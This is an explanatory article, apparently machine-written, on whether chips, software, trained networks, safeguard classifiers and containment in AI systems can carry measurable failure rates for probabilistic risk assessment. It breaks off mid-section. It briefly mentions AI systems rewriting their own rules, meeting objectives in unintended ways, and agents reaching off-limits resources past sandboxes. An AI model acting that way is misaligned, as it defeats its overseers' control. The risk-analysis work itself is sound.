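# Which parts of AI systems could carry measurable failure rates

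## What a part needs in order to have a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures engineers expect from a part per unit of use, such as an hour of running. Analysts use these rates in probabilistic risk assessment, a method for estimating the chance of an accident that has never happened. They split the accident into smaller failures that would have to occur together or in sequence, find the probability of each in operating records, and combine these to get the probability of the whole accident. The nuclear, aerospace and chemical industries have relied on the method for decades. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now want something similar, because the AI accidents that worry them most have no track record either. Whether they can have it depends a good deal on whether AI systems contain parts that fail at a measurable rate.

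### How the reactor engineers did it

The first large-scale use of the method was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400, and led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", because no commercial reactor of the type in question had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The historian Wellock, in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes Rasmussen's 1972 proposal to calculate and add up the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures, using better computers and a growing stock of operating data. Engineers already drew fault trees, the diagrams at the centre of this plan, but according to the American Nuclear Society,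 they had used them only to compare variants of a design, because data were scarce and unforeseen mishaps were possible.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works, with every path ending in a definite state of the plant. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event, such as "emergency cooling does not run", through AND and OR gates to the combinations of single-part failures that would produce it.

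Some invented numbers show the arithmetic. Suppose emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. Each pump fails to start 3 times in 1,000 and the valve fails to open once in 1,000. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the valve does, so its probability of failure is roughly 0.003 × 0.003 + 0.001, or about 0.001. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, a burst followed by no cooling comes to about one in a million per reactor per year. (Multiplying the two pump figures assumes that the pumps fail independently, which is often false.)

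The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated every failure as possible and gave it a probability, whereas earlier safety analyses had specified some redundancy in the design and then ignored the possibility that the safety systems could fail completely. Its team traced thousands of accident paths, using data on failed pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. They put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody could prove the list of accident paths was complete.

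Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) name the reactor study as a particular inspiration for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. One reason they give is that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit all recommend that developers assess large-scale risks but largely leave the method undefined. Another is that companies' own safety frameworks often rely on capability tests, which can show that a model is able to do something dangerous but not how often harm would follow. With a probability, a regulator could compare one risk with another, or judge whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, add that current assessments tend to test a selection of hazards, chosen on unwritten assumptions.

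### Rates, demands and exposure

Reliability engineers use two numbers, depending on how a part operates. For a part that runs continuously, they use the failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, such as per device-hour. Exposure is the total hours run or demands made while counting failures. For a part that operates only when needed, they use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the part fails on a single demand.

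Some parts need both a failure rate per attempt and a failure rate per hour. The emergency diesel generators of a nuclear plant, for example, have to start and then keep running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data* (1975), an appendix to the reactor study, gives a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 for failing to start, and 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100 per hour for breaking down under emergency load. These rates are high for a single machine, which is one reason plants install several.

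A part with a constant failure rate λ has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of failing at least once in time t, or about λt when λt is small. The average time between failures is 1/λ. If a standby part can break unnoticed while it waits and technicians test it every τ hours, a breakdown goes undiscovered for τ/2 hours on average, so the pfd is about λτ/2. In the reactor study, the test interval was often 720 hours, or a month. At that interval, a standby pump with a λ of 8 failures per million hours has a pfd of about 0.003.

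Chip makers work with much smaller rates, which they measure in FIT ("failures in time"), or failures per billion device-hours. A chip rated at 1,000 FIT fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years, so a cluster of 10,000 such chips has a failure about every 100 hours.

Both λ and pfd hold only for a given operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a part meets in use. The commission therefore listed separate rates for pumps in normal and in extreme environments. Years of running without failure in a dry hall are only weak evidence that the same pump will work in the steam from a burst pipe.

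### Counting failures, including none

The estimated failure rate λ is the number of failures n divided by the hours of exposure T. For 1972, reactor operators reported about 700 failures and anomalies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept the 303 that were relevant to safety and came from the 17 plants that had operated all year. Pumps accounted for 8%, or about 24 failures. The commission then divided the number of failures by plants × components per plant × 8,760 hours. As an illustration, if each plant had 20 pumps of the relevant kind, the exposure would be 17 × 20 × 8,760, or just under 3 million pump-hours, and λ would be about 8 failures per million hours, or 8,000 FIT.

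How far to trust that figure depends first on the number of failures. If failures arrive independently and at a constant rate, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, and a 95% confidence interval for the rate λ runs from χ²(0.025; 2n)/2T to χ²(0.975; 2n+2)/2T. Here χ²(q; k) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability q. For 24 failures, the interval is 15.4 to 35.7 for the expected count and about 5 to 12 per million hours for the rate, so each limit is within a factor of about 1.5 of the estimate.

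The interval covers only chance variation in the count. The commission's own 90% bounds on its component estimates were typically a factor of 3 to 10 wide, and it told readers not to rely on them because they left out the error from pooling different makes of component that fail in different ways. The other records it consulted, from the military, NASA and industry, agreed only to within one or two powers of ten, so it gave each component a range, usually that wide. It accepted such imprecise inputs because a risk estimate accurate to about a power of ten was enough for its purpose.

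A part that has never failed can still be given an upper bound on its failure rate. If its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p, the chance of N independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives p ≈ 3/N, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a pfd below one in a million at 95% confidence therefore takes about 3 million independent demands without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million demands, and two raise it to 6.3 million. The same rule works for hours of operation. To support a rate below one FIT (one failure per billion hours), a fleet of 100,000 chips would have to run for about 3.4 years without a failure.

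Three million rewordings of one question to a chatbot amount to far fewer than three million independent demands. If real users mostly ask something else, the test has also sampled the wrong operational profile.

The rule also shows why Rasmussen's team built its estimate from components such as pumps, which fail often enough to count. Two hundred reactor-years without a melted core support only the claim that the rate is below 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor per year. The team's estimate was 300 times lower, at one in 20,000. Confirming that from whole reactors alone would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a melt.

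### Five conditions

A failure rate is worth putting into a fault tree only if five conditions hold. The list summarizes standard reliability practice so that the parts of AI systems can be tested against it. No standards body has issued it in this form.

1. There is a definable part, with a boundary clear enough that two people counting failures would agree on what lies inside it.
2. Its failure is observable: someone can tell that the part has failed, and can tell soon enough to log it.
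3. Somebody has counted the exposure. Without the hours or demands there is a pile of incidents and no rate.
4. The rate is stable, so that a figure from last year's use still applies to next year's.
5. There is a known link from failure to harm, which gives the part a place in the tree.

A cooling pump meets all five requirements. It has a casing and a model number, and plants own many like it. Its failures are easy to see, since it either doesn't start or stops moving water, and the monthly test reveals any failure that happened in standby. Its hours and test starts are easy to count in principle, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained that operators had recorded reactor history with little thought for statistics, and its staff had to extract the figures by hand.

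Ensuring stability took more care. Because the calculation assumed a constant rate, the commission included only plants that had operated for all of 1972. Rasmussen's team also warned against multiplying its core-melt figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in 2000, since the reactors built in the meantime would be different. The same warning clearly applies to AI, where a new model may replace the last one within months.

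The fifth condition is independent of the other four. An engineer could measure the failure rate of the freezer in a plant's canteen very precisely, but the number would have no place in the fault tree. The tree does show how the pump's failure can lead to an accident. If the pump and its twin both fail, the emergency cooling stops and the core overheats.

### The parts of an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are mostly chatbots and agents built on large language models (an agent is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on a computer). They run on accelerator chips, which do many multiplications in parallel. Training a large model occupies thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Chips suffer random hardware failures, which physical defects or degradation cause at unpredictable times. Sometimes a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error, a fault known as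 silent data corruption (SDC), which makes the second condition harder to meet.

The chips run software that people wrote line by line. Some of it spreads a model's training across many machines, and some of it serves the finished model (runs it for users). Faults in this software are systematic, meaning that a mistake in the design or code recurs whenever the triggering conditions do.

A trained network, or model, consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training software adjusts until the network's outputs are close to the wanted ones. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work internally, look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's units and connections said to carry out one behaviour. If circuits are real and separable, they would be the nearest thing a network has to components like pumps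 and valves.

Developers also surround the network with safeguard classifiers, models that screen another model's inputs or outputs and can block them. An agent also has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and some form of containment that limits what the tools can reach. Containment can be an isolated machine, a set of permissions or rules about network traffic. Jackson and colleagues argue that harm comes from the whole arrangement, so they count the tools, the interfaces and the surrounding program code as part of the system whose risk needs modelling.

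| Part | What would count as a failure | Possible unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chip | A crash, or a wrong result with no error | Device-hour |
| Training and serving software | A job stops, or the model runs with an undetected fault | Job, or hour of service |
| Safeguard classifier | A harmful request or answer gets through | Screened request |
| Circuit | The circuit does not produce its supposed behaviour | Unclear |
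| Whole model | An output or action outside set limits | Request, or task |
| Tools and containment | An agent reaches something off limits | Attempt, or agent-hour |

The last column is easy to fill in except for circuits, because developers don't log how often a network uses one. The middle column is harder than it seems, because two people may well disagree about whether an answer was harmful, even though they will agree that a chip has crashed.

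### What carries over from reactors

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that component failure rates can be as useful for assessing AI as they were for reactors. An engineer can assess a power grid by drawing its generators, transformers and breakers, noting which stand in series and which back each other up, and combining their known failure rates. They accept that the same approach works for conventional software with well-defined modules, but say that modern AIs "cannot be easily broken into smaller mechanistic subcomponents", despite the best efforts of interpretability researchers.

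Their second objection is that the rules a trained network follows are opaque and can change over time. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), a new release or, in advanced cases, the AI itself may rewrite them. A mean time between failures calculated for one version then describes a system that no longer exists. Such a system may also fail in ways its designers never thought of, for instance by meeting its objective in a way they did not intend, and a fault tree drawn beforehand would have no branch for such failures.

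In terms of the five conditions, the first objection is that there is no definable part, and the second is that there is no stable rate. Treating the whole network as one part avoids the first objection but not the second. Freezing a model's weights removes one source of change, but users can still bring new kinds of request. Neither objection applies to accelerator chips, which are the kind of hardware that Wisakanto and colleagues use as their contrast. Their argument is strong against a fault tree drawn through the inside of a neural network and much weaker against one that includes the equipment around it.

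The proposed method keeps the outline of the old one but changes the contents. Assessors work through aspects of a system (its capabilities, its domain knowledge, and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do) and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place likelihood and severity in bands about a power of ten wide. The reactor engineers' ranges were often wider than that, but they had better evidence. The commission drew its ranges around points taken from failure records and checked them against reactor incidents. An assessor of an AI catastrophe has test results, some incident reports and a great deal of judgement, so two bands of equal width can deserve quite different amounts of trust.

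Jackson and colleagues divide the inheritance more evenly. They think the basic procedure transfers: break a complex failure into sub-events that somebody can observe, assign probabilities to them, and carry those through a logical structure to a total. What does not transfer without heavy adaptation, in their view, is the assumption that analysts can specify the ways of failing in advance. That suits machines with well-characterised components. Language models work in open-ended settings, have opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that hide the error. (The two papers are not independent testimony, since Wisakanto is also among the authors of the second.)

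The sub-events here are mostly steps in an attack. One of the two proposals compared, from Murray and colleagues, multiplies how often attackers try, how likely they are to get through every step, and how much damage follows. Experts then estimate how much each number should change given a model's benchmark scores. The other proposal arranges attackers, defences and capabilities in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. Both proposals treat the AI system mainly as something that makes the steps easier or harder.

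AI risk modelling has kept the reactor study's event trees, which break an accident into steps, but has mostly dropped its fault trees, which trace a machine's failure to its parts. Dropping them is reasonable for the risks that Jackson and colleagues chiefly address, such as criminals using a model to break into computer networks, because the model may be working exactly as built. It is less reasonable where the harm would begin with something breaking, such as a classifier that misses a request or a sandbox that leaks.

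## Whether software and trained networks can have a failure rate at all

Unlike pumps and chips, classifiers, serving software and trained networks do not wear out. Engineers argued about whether ordinary software can have a failure rate long before anyone wanted one for a neural network, and most of that argument carries over to trained weights.

### Random and systematic failures

Many engineers who build electronic safety equipment, such as a controller that opens a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, follow IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). On an engineers' mailing list, Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist at the University of Bielefeld, explained that a random hardware failure, as the IEC defines it, means that "your kit breaks" (Ladkin 2018, *Systematic and random error in systems*). Replacing the broken part, such as a burnt-out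 relay, fixes this kind of failure. The IEC defines a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar will remove it. Reinstalling a program that divides by zero, for example, does not remove the fault. The IEC counts every failure that is not a random hardware failure as systematic, including all software failures.

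What engineers have to do about a failure depends on whether it is classed as random or systematic. The IEC gives each safety function (a job that protects people, such as opening a relief valve) one of four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each level sets a ceiling on the probability of dangerous failure, from one in ten demands at SIL 1 to one in 10,000 at SIL 4. For random hardware failures, engineers calculate a figure from component failure rates and compare it with the ceiling. For systematic failures, they calculate no figure and instead work through lists of recommended development techniques. The more of these they have used, the higher the "systematic capability" they can claim. Software with a systematic capability of 3 may implement a SIL 3 function without anyone showing how often it fails.

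If a safety function has a numerical limit on its failure rate and software carries out part of it, the software inherits a limit too. As Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) pointed out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, it is odd that the IEC doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets this limit. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had demonstrated this to an assessor's satisfaction.

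The IEC explains in a note to its definitions that engineers can predict the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but cannot easily predict the events that lead to systematic failures. According to the consultancy exida, in *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the committee also reasoned that a design change could permanently fix a systematic fault. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, confirmed that the committee deliberately left out probabilities for systematic failures and called the subject controversial. He thinks the general idea is roughly right, since software written with rigorous mathematical tools deserves more trust than code from an unsupervised contractor. But he objects that the assessor checks only whether the developers used such a tool, not how they used it or for what.

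Declining to estimate a software failure rate can mislead engineers, because the analyst who draws the fault tree still has to enter a value for the software. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, illustrates this with an invented fault tree. A system fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the backup 1 in 100. Analysts commonly assign software an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to cause nearly all system failures. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, it and its backup fail together at a rate of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence. That is ten times the rate for C, so the engineers should have been working on the software and its backup.

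### The argument against a rate, and Littlewood's reply

The case that software cannot have a failure rate goes like this:

1. Software does not wear out. Any fault in a program is there from the first day.
2. The same input gives the same result. A program that has failed on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault.
3. So chance plays no part in whether a program fails. It is either correct or incorrect.
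4. A failure rate measures chance events, so software has none.

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli acknowledged in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that, in one sense, "software reliability is meaningless" because faults are present throughout a program's life. They still treated software failures as random because a program receives unpredictable inputs from its surroundings.

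Bev Littlewood has made this reply most fully. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) argued that the word "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault becomes a failure, not the sequence of failures that users see. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next turn up, so nobody knows when the next failure will come. The same measures of reliability therefore suit both software and hardware. The mistake is in the step from 2 to 3, which treats a fact about the program as a claim about the program in use.

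Ladkin and Littlewood put this in symbols. Let Corr(d) be 1 if the program handles input d correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Distr(d) be the probability that the next input is d, so that Distr is the operational profile. The probability of failure on demand is then

pfd = Σ Distr(d) × (1 − Corr(d)), summed over all possible inputs.

Whether a program handles a given input correctly (Corr) is deterministic, so the chance of failure comes entirely from how often each input occurs (Distr). Suppose a booking program crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. If one customer in 500 has such a name, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.002. If the company opens an office in Dublin, where perhaps one customer in 20 has such a name, the same program has a pfd of 0.05 there.

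A program's failure rate depends on its users as well as on the program itself. Littlewood noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not predict a program's reliability on one selection of inputs by testing it on another.

The reply refutes the claim that a rate cannot exist, but it doesn't answer the IEC's more practical objection that nobody can measure the rate well. Some faults are extremely rare. Littlewood cites a study by Adams of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in about 5,000 years of running.

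### The statistical route in the standard

The IEC offers an optional way to estimate software's failure rate. Annex D of the standard's seventh part has guidelines for judging existing software from its operating record. The calculation is the rule of three with 4.6 in place of 3, which raises the confidence level to 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables give the failure-free record required for each of the four safety integrity levels as follows, with the years counted for a single unit.

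| Level | Ceiling per demand | Failure-free demands | Ceiling per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 (53 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 460 | 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million (525 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 46 million (5,250 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 460 million (52,500 years) |

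The figures are valid only under conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood think engineers routinely ignore. The chance of failure must stay constant. Someone must have noticed every failure, including any that another fault masked. The program's output must depend only on its current input, not on earlier runs. Future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones.

A supplier's operating record is a reliable guide to how often software will fail in a customer's plant only if the inputs match exactly. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's record won't include the mode, since nobody regards it as normal use. If the combination occurs now and then in a customer's plant, the software will fail there now and then, even if the inputs are otherwise the same.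 Developers can also be wrong about which inputs affect a program. One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

Software that remembers earlier inputs can still meet the condition about leftovers. A controller that watches for a fast rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but engineers can treat all the readings since the last reset as a single input, and the mathematics then applies. This approach causes trouble for software that rarely resets. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, easily enough for SIL 3 by the table. Everything that went into the system between start-up and shut-down counts as one input, and a sequence that long will almost certainly never recur. They could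 not see how the client would show that future use would match the recorded use.

Specialists broadly agree that Annex D of IEC 61508 is too thin but disagree about what to add, according to a post by the chair of the German committee that follows the standard (*IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). The standard's third edition will revise the annex with new wording, explanations and examples (IEC, 2026).

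### How long a test would take

Butler and Finelli's own objection is that testing would take too long. Aircraft engineers want critical systems to fail less than about once in a billion hours. A program that just meets that standard runs for an average of a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before its first failure, and one failure is a poor basis for an estimate. Demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli's worked example is ten times stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114,000 years with ten, and they thought test budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

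One shortcut is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. Extrapolating from those results, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to run several separately written versions and combine their outputs by vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, which limits the benefit.

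Modest claims are still possible. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station, about 100,000 lines of code, went through the number of tests needed to show a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000. According to Littlewood, the tests did not represent real demands closely enough to support a direct statistical claim. Experts considered them along with analysis of the code and evidence about how it was written, and settled on 1 in 1,000. The operators originally needed 1 in 10,000, but a review of the plant's safety case showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

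Butler and Finelli's figures also depend on how many units can run at once. An AI developer can run 100,000 copies of a model, which together log a billion hours in about 14 months. The copies share every fault, but their combined hours still count as long as each copy receives its own independent draw of realistic inputs. The bottleneck then becomes deciding whether each answer is right, a step Butler and Finelli mention in passing. This often takes longer than producing the answer. A computer can usually check a flight controller's output against a specification, but a person has to read a chatbot's medical advice to judge it.

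### What changes with trained weights

The second premise, that the same input gives the same result, isn't true of most language models. The network itself does arithmetic on fixed weights, and for a given text it produces a list of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The serving software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which engineers call sampling, and repeats the process, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, a group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, describes learned components in general as different from classical software because they are fundamentally stochastic and take their behaviour from data instead of instructions.

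A model that samples its outputs might give dangerous instructions 3 times in 10 when someone phrases a request a certain way, even though no hardware has broken. The cause lies in the weights and the data that shaped them, every copy of the model has it, and it stays until someone changes the model. By the IEC's definition, this is a systematic failure, not a random hardware failure. That classification fits less well with a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reproduced in the drilling industry's glossary, IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, which defines a systematic failure as one that occurs with probability 1 whenever its conditions hold.

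Littlewood's formula needs only a small change. Replace 1 − Corr(d), which is always 0 or 1, with q(d), the chance that the model fails on input d, which can be anything in between. The pfd is still an average over the operational profile:

pfd = Σ Distr(d) × q(d).

Models with the same probability of failure on demand (pfd) can behave very differently. One model might fail 1% of the time on every request, while another always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Both have a pfd of 0.01, but retrying a failed request nearly always works with the first model and never works with the second. If a tester runs 100 randomly chosen requests 100 times each, the first model will fail about 100 times. The second has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 runs, because the 100 requests may not include a bad one. Repeating a request measures only q, the failure probability for that request.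 Measuring the pfd requires fresh requests from real use.

Conversations fit the scheme fairly well. A chatbot that starts each conversation from the same state is like the temperature controller, and each whole conversation can count as one demand. This doesn't work for a system that keeps notes about its users between sessions, or for an agent that keeps files from one task to the next.

The operational profile is a harder problem. Ashmore could sometimes avoid it by testing every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags has about 134 million possible inputs, which an ordinary 32-core machine could try within a day. No one can do that with free text. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that general-purpose models are intractable to assess because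 nobody has defined the conditions in which they are supposed to work. She proposes borrowing the operational design domain, a written description of those conditions, from self-driving cars. Writing one would take a developer some way towards stating an operational profile.

Khlaaf also rejects measuring software or AI through failure rates. She calls it technically infeasible and says it wouldn't reveal the design flaws that cause the failures. "Infeasible" seems too strong, since 4,600 well-chosen demands are enough for a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. She is right that this number can't be used to identify what to repair, but a fault tree requires only the number.

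### What retraining does to the record

According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a program changed after a dangerous failure "constitutes a new item". Littlewood likewise recommends, as the cautious course, counting only the failure-free running since the latest fix, because a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount and he sees no good ground for trusting one except a long run afterwards without trouble. Hardware engineers have a similar rule. Borres (2026), in *Using Safety Application Notes to Aid Safety Designs*, explains that they can claim credit for field experience under the IEC's hardware requirements only if the components have stayed "essentially unchanged", and that the most demanding grade requires 10 million hours and at least two years of use.

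The effects of retraining are probably harder to trace than those of an ordinary bug fix. A programmer who edits one function can often show that the others never call it. Fine-tuning may shift any of a model's weights, and nobody can read the new weights to see which behaviours are unchanged. An update meant to stop one kind of bad answer could change answers on unrelated subjects.

A model that its developer replaces every few months would never reach two years of use, but a popular service can build up a new record quickly. Suppose a release handles 10 million requests a day for eight weeks. If somebody checked all 560 million answers and found no failures, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure on demand (pfd) would be about 5 in a billion. If reviewers checked a random 10,000 and found no failures, the bound would be 3 in 10,000. The record is therefore limited by the amount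 of checking, which developers have to repeat for each release.

Developers can keep their test questions and run them on the new version, which engineers call regression testing. This catches old faults that have come back. IEC (2026) lists requirements for it among the additions to the software part of the new edition. The results are weak evidence for a failure rate if the developers have already adjusted the model until it passed, because the questions are then no longer a random sample of what users will ask.

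### Standards for AI in safety functions

The main international document on the subject is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It describes risk factors and available methods for three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. When a conventional safety function guards the equipment, engineers largely don't need the network's failure rate. For example, if an AI plans a robot's movements and a simple hard-wired circuit cuts the power whenever a person steps too close, the circuit can carry the safety integrity level. When the AI is inside the safety function, somebody has to decide what evidence about the network is good enough.

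TR 5469 was still current in August 2026. ISO and the IEC are working on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part in May 2024, and the comment period for a committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026. ISO published a separate document for car makers, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024.

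The third edition of IEC 61508 is still in development. Voting on its software part is due to close on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the edition to appear in early 2027. The software part has a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems. Alexeev (2025), a consultant, writes that the new edition also makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms, though without much detail. He thinks it is still quite unclear how much statistical testing such an algorithm needs.

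## Accelerator faults and silent data corruption

Accelerator chips fail physically, so the dispute over whether software can have a failure rate does not apply to them. Nearly all the published figures are for graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator, and mostly for two Nvidia models, the A100 and its successor, the H100. Data centre operators know how many hours their GPUs run and log most of the errors that the GPUs report, but errors that GPUs don't report are harder to count.

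### Crashes, memory errors and wrong answers

Meta sorts the hardware faults in its data centres into three classes. In a static fault, the simplest class, a device does not power on and a health check finds it. Transient faults appear only under certain loads or temperatures, and engineers catch them by setting software traps for those conditions. The third class is silent data corruption (SDC), in which a wrong result leaves no trace that either method can detect.

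GPUs protect memory with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. In the A100 and H100, ECC corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two. Two flipped bits raise an alarm, and the program using that memory usually stops. The parts of the chip that do arithmetic have fewer such checks, and *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) traces silent data corruption to faults in this unprotected logic. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of these faults to factory defects that testing missed, and others to failures early in a chip's life or to wear. Many are intermittent, because a weak transistor may give a wrong answer only at a certain voltage or for certain numbers. A cosmic ray can also flip a bit once in a healthy chip.

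Meta reports about one silent corruption fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays. Neither figure is a failure rate, because Meta doesn't give the period over which it counted faults. One fault per thousand devices each month would be twelve times the rate of one per thousand each year.

### Rates for logged errors

Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, compared two generations of chip using logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. They analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. Because one fault can fill a log with copies of the same message, they merged identical messages that came from one GPU within five seconds of each other.

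The A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors, or one per 283,000 GPU-hours, and the newer H100s had 24, or one per 89,000. That is about 3,500 FIT (failures per billion device-hours) for the A100s and 11,300 for the H100s. The 95% intervals do not overlap, so the H100's memory failed more often. Most of the difference comes from the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory. Per gigabyte, its average time between errors was only 24% shorter.

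The newer H100 did far better than the A100 in other components. A small processor on each GPU, which takes over work from the driver software, failed 3,857 times on the A100s and 3 times on the H100s. Connections between GPUs failed 1,922 times on the A100s and never on the H100s. Cui and colleagues credit tighter packaging and improved drivers. Using the A100's failure rates to predict the H100's would have underestimated memory failures by a factor of three and overestimated failures of the small processor by a factor of nearly 300.

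A measured failure rate depends as much on how errors are counted as on the chip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported 38,905 uncontained GPU memory errors. A single GPU produced 99% of them, and one fault continued for 17 days before anyone reset the chip. The later version excludes the testing period and the A40, a GPU of the same generation meant for lighter work, and reports 11 uncontained memory errors for the A100s.

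*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared Delta with two other supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter, over 67.77 million GPU-hours and found double-bit memory errors about 2,500 times as frequent on Polaris as on Delta. Most of this gap also comes from repeated errors within a few events. Delta had 9 errors in 2 separate events, Polaris had 39,837 in 44, and Perlmutter had 17,926 in 77. Counting events gives 0.27 per million GPU-hours on Delta, 3.0 on Polaris and 1.7 on Perlmutter. The largest gap is then a factor of 11, which is still a lot for machines with mostly the same chips. Errors correlated only weakly with temperature, power draw and how busy the GPUs were.

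Zhu and colleagues also report data that can test whether the error rate is constant. If it were, the gaps between errors would follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. On Delta, the gap between corrected single-bit errors averaged 25 hours, with a standard deviation of 68 hours. For double-bit errors on Perlmutter, the mean was 110 hours and the standard deviation 199 hours. Errors therefore cluster, and an estimate based on the mean time between errors can be accurate for a year's total but far off for the next week.

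### The Llama 3 run

The best-known record of how such faults affect one large job comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The run used about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 × 54 × 24), so it stopped about 197 times per 10 million GPU-hours.

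Meta attributes more than 66% of the interruptions, or at least 277, to hardware, including on-chip memory, the high-bandwidth memory beside the chip, processing units and network switches. It attributes six, or 1.4%, to silent data corruption. The remainder would include bugs in the training software.

These figures date from 2024 and describe a single run, and the 197 is a total for the whole installation, including the network, divided by the number of GPUs. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 131,072 of them would stop about every 23 minutes. An academic projection based on Meta's production clusters puts the interval at 14 minutes. When a job crashes, engineers restart it from the last saved copy of the weights, so the damage is mostly lost time and money.

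### How AEGIS finds silent errors

The best data on silent errors come from AEGIS, a detector that ByteDance engineers built with researchers at Tsinghua University and ran on the company's own training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

AEGIS runs quick checks alongside training to flag suspicious calculations, then uses a slower check to confirm or dismiss each one.

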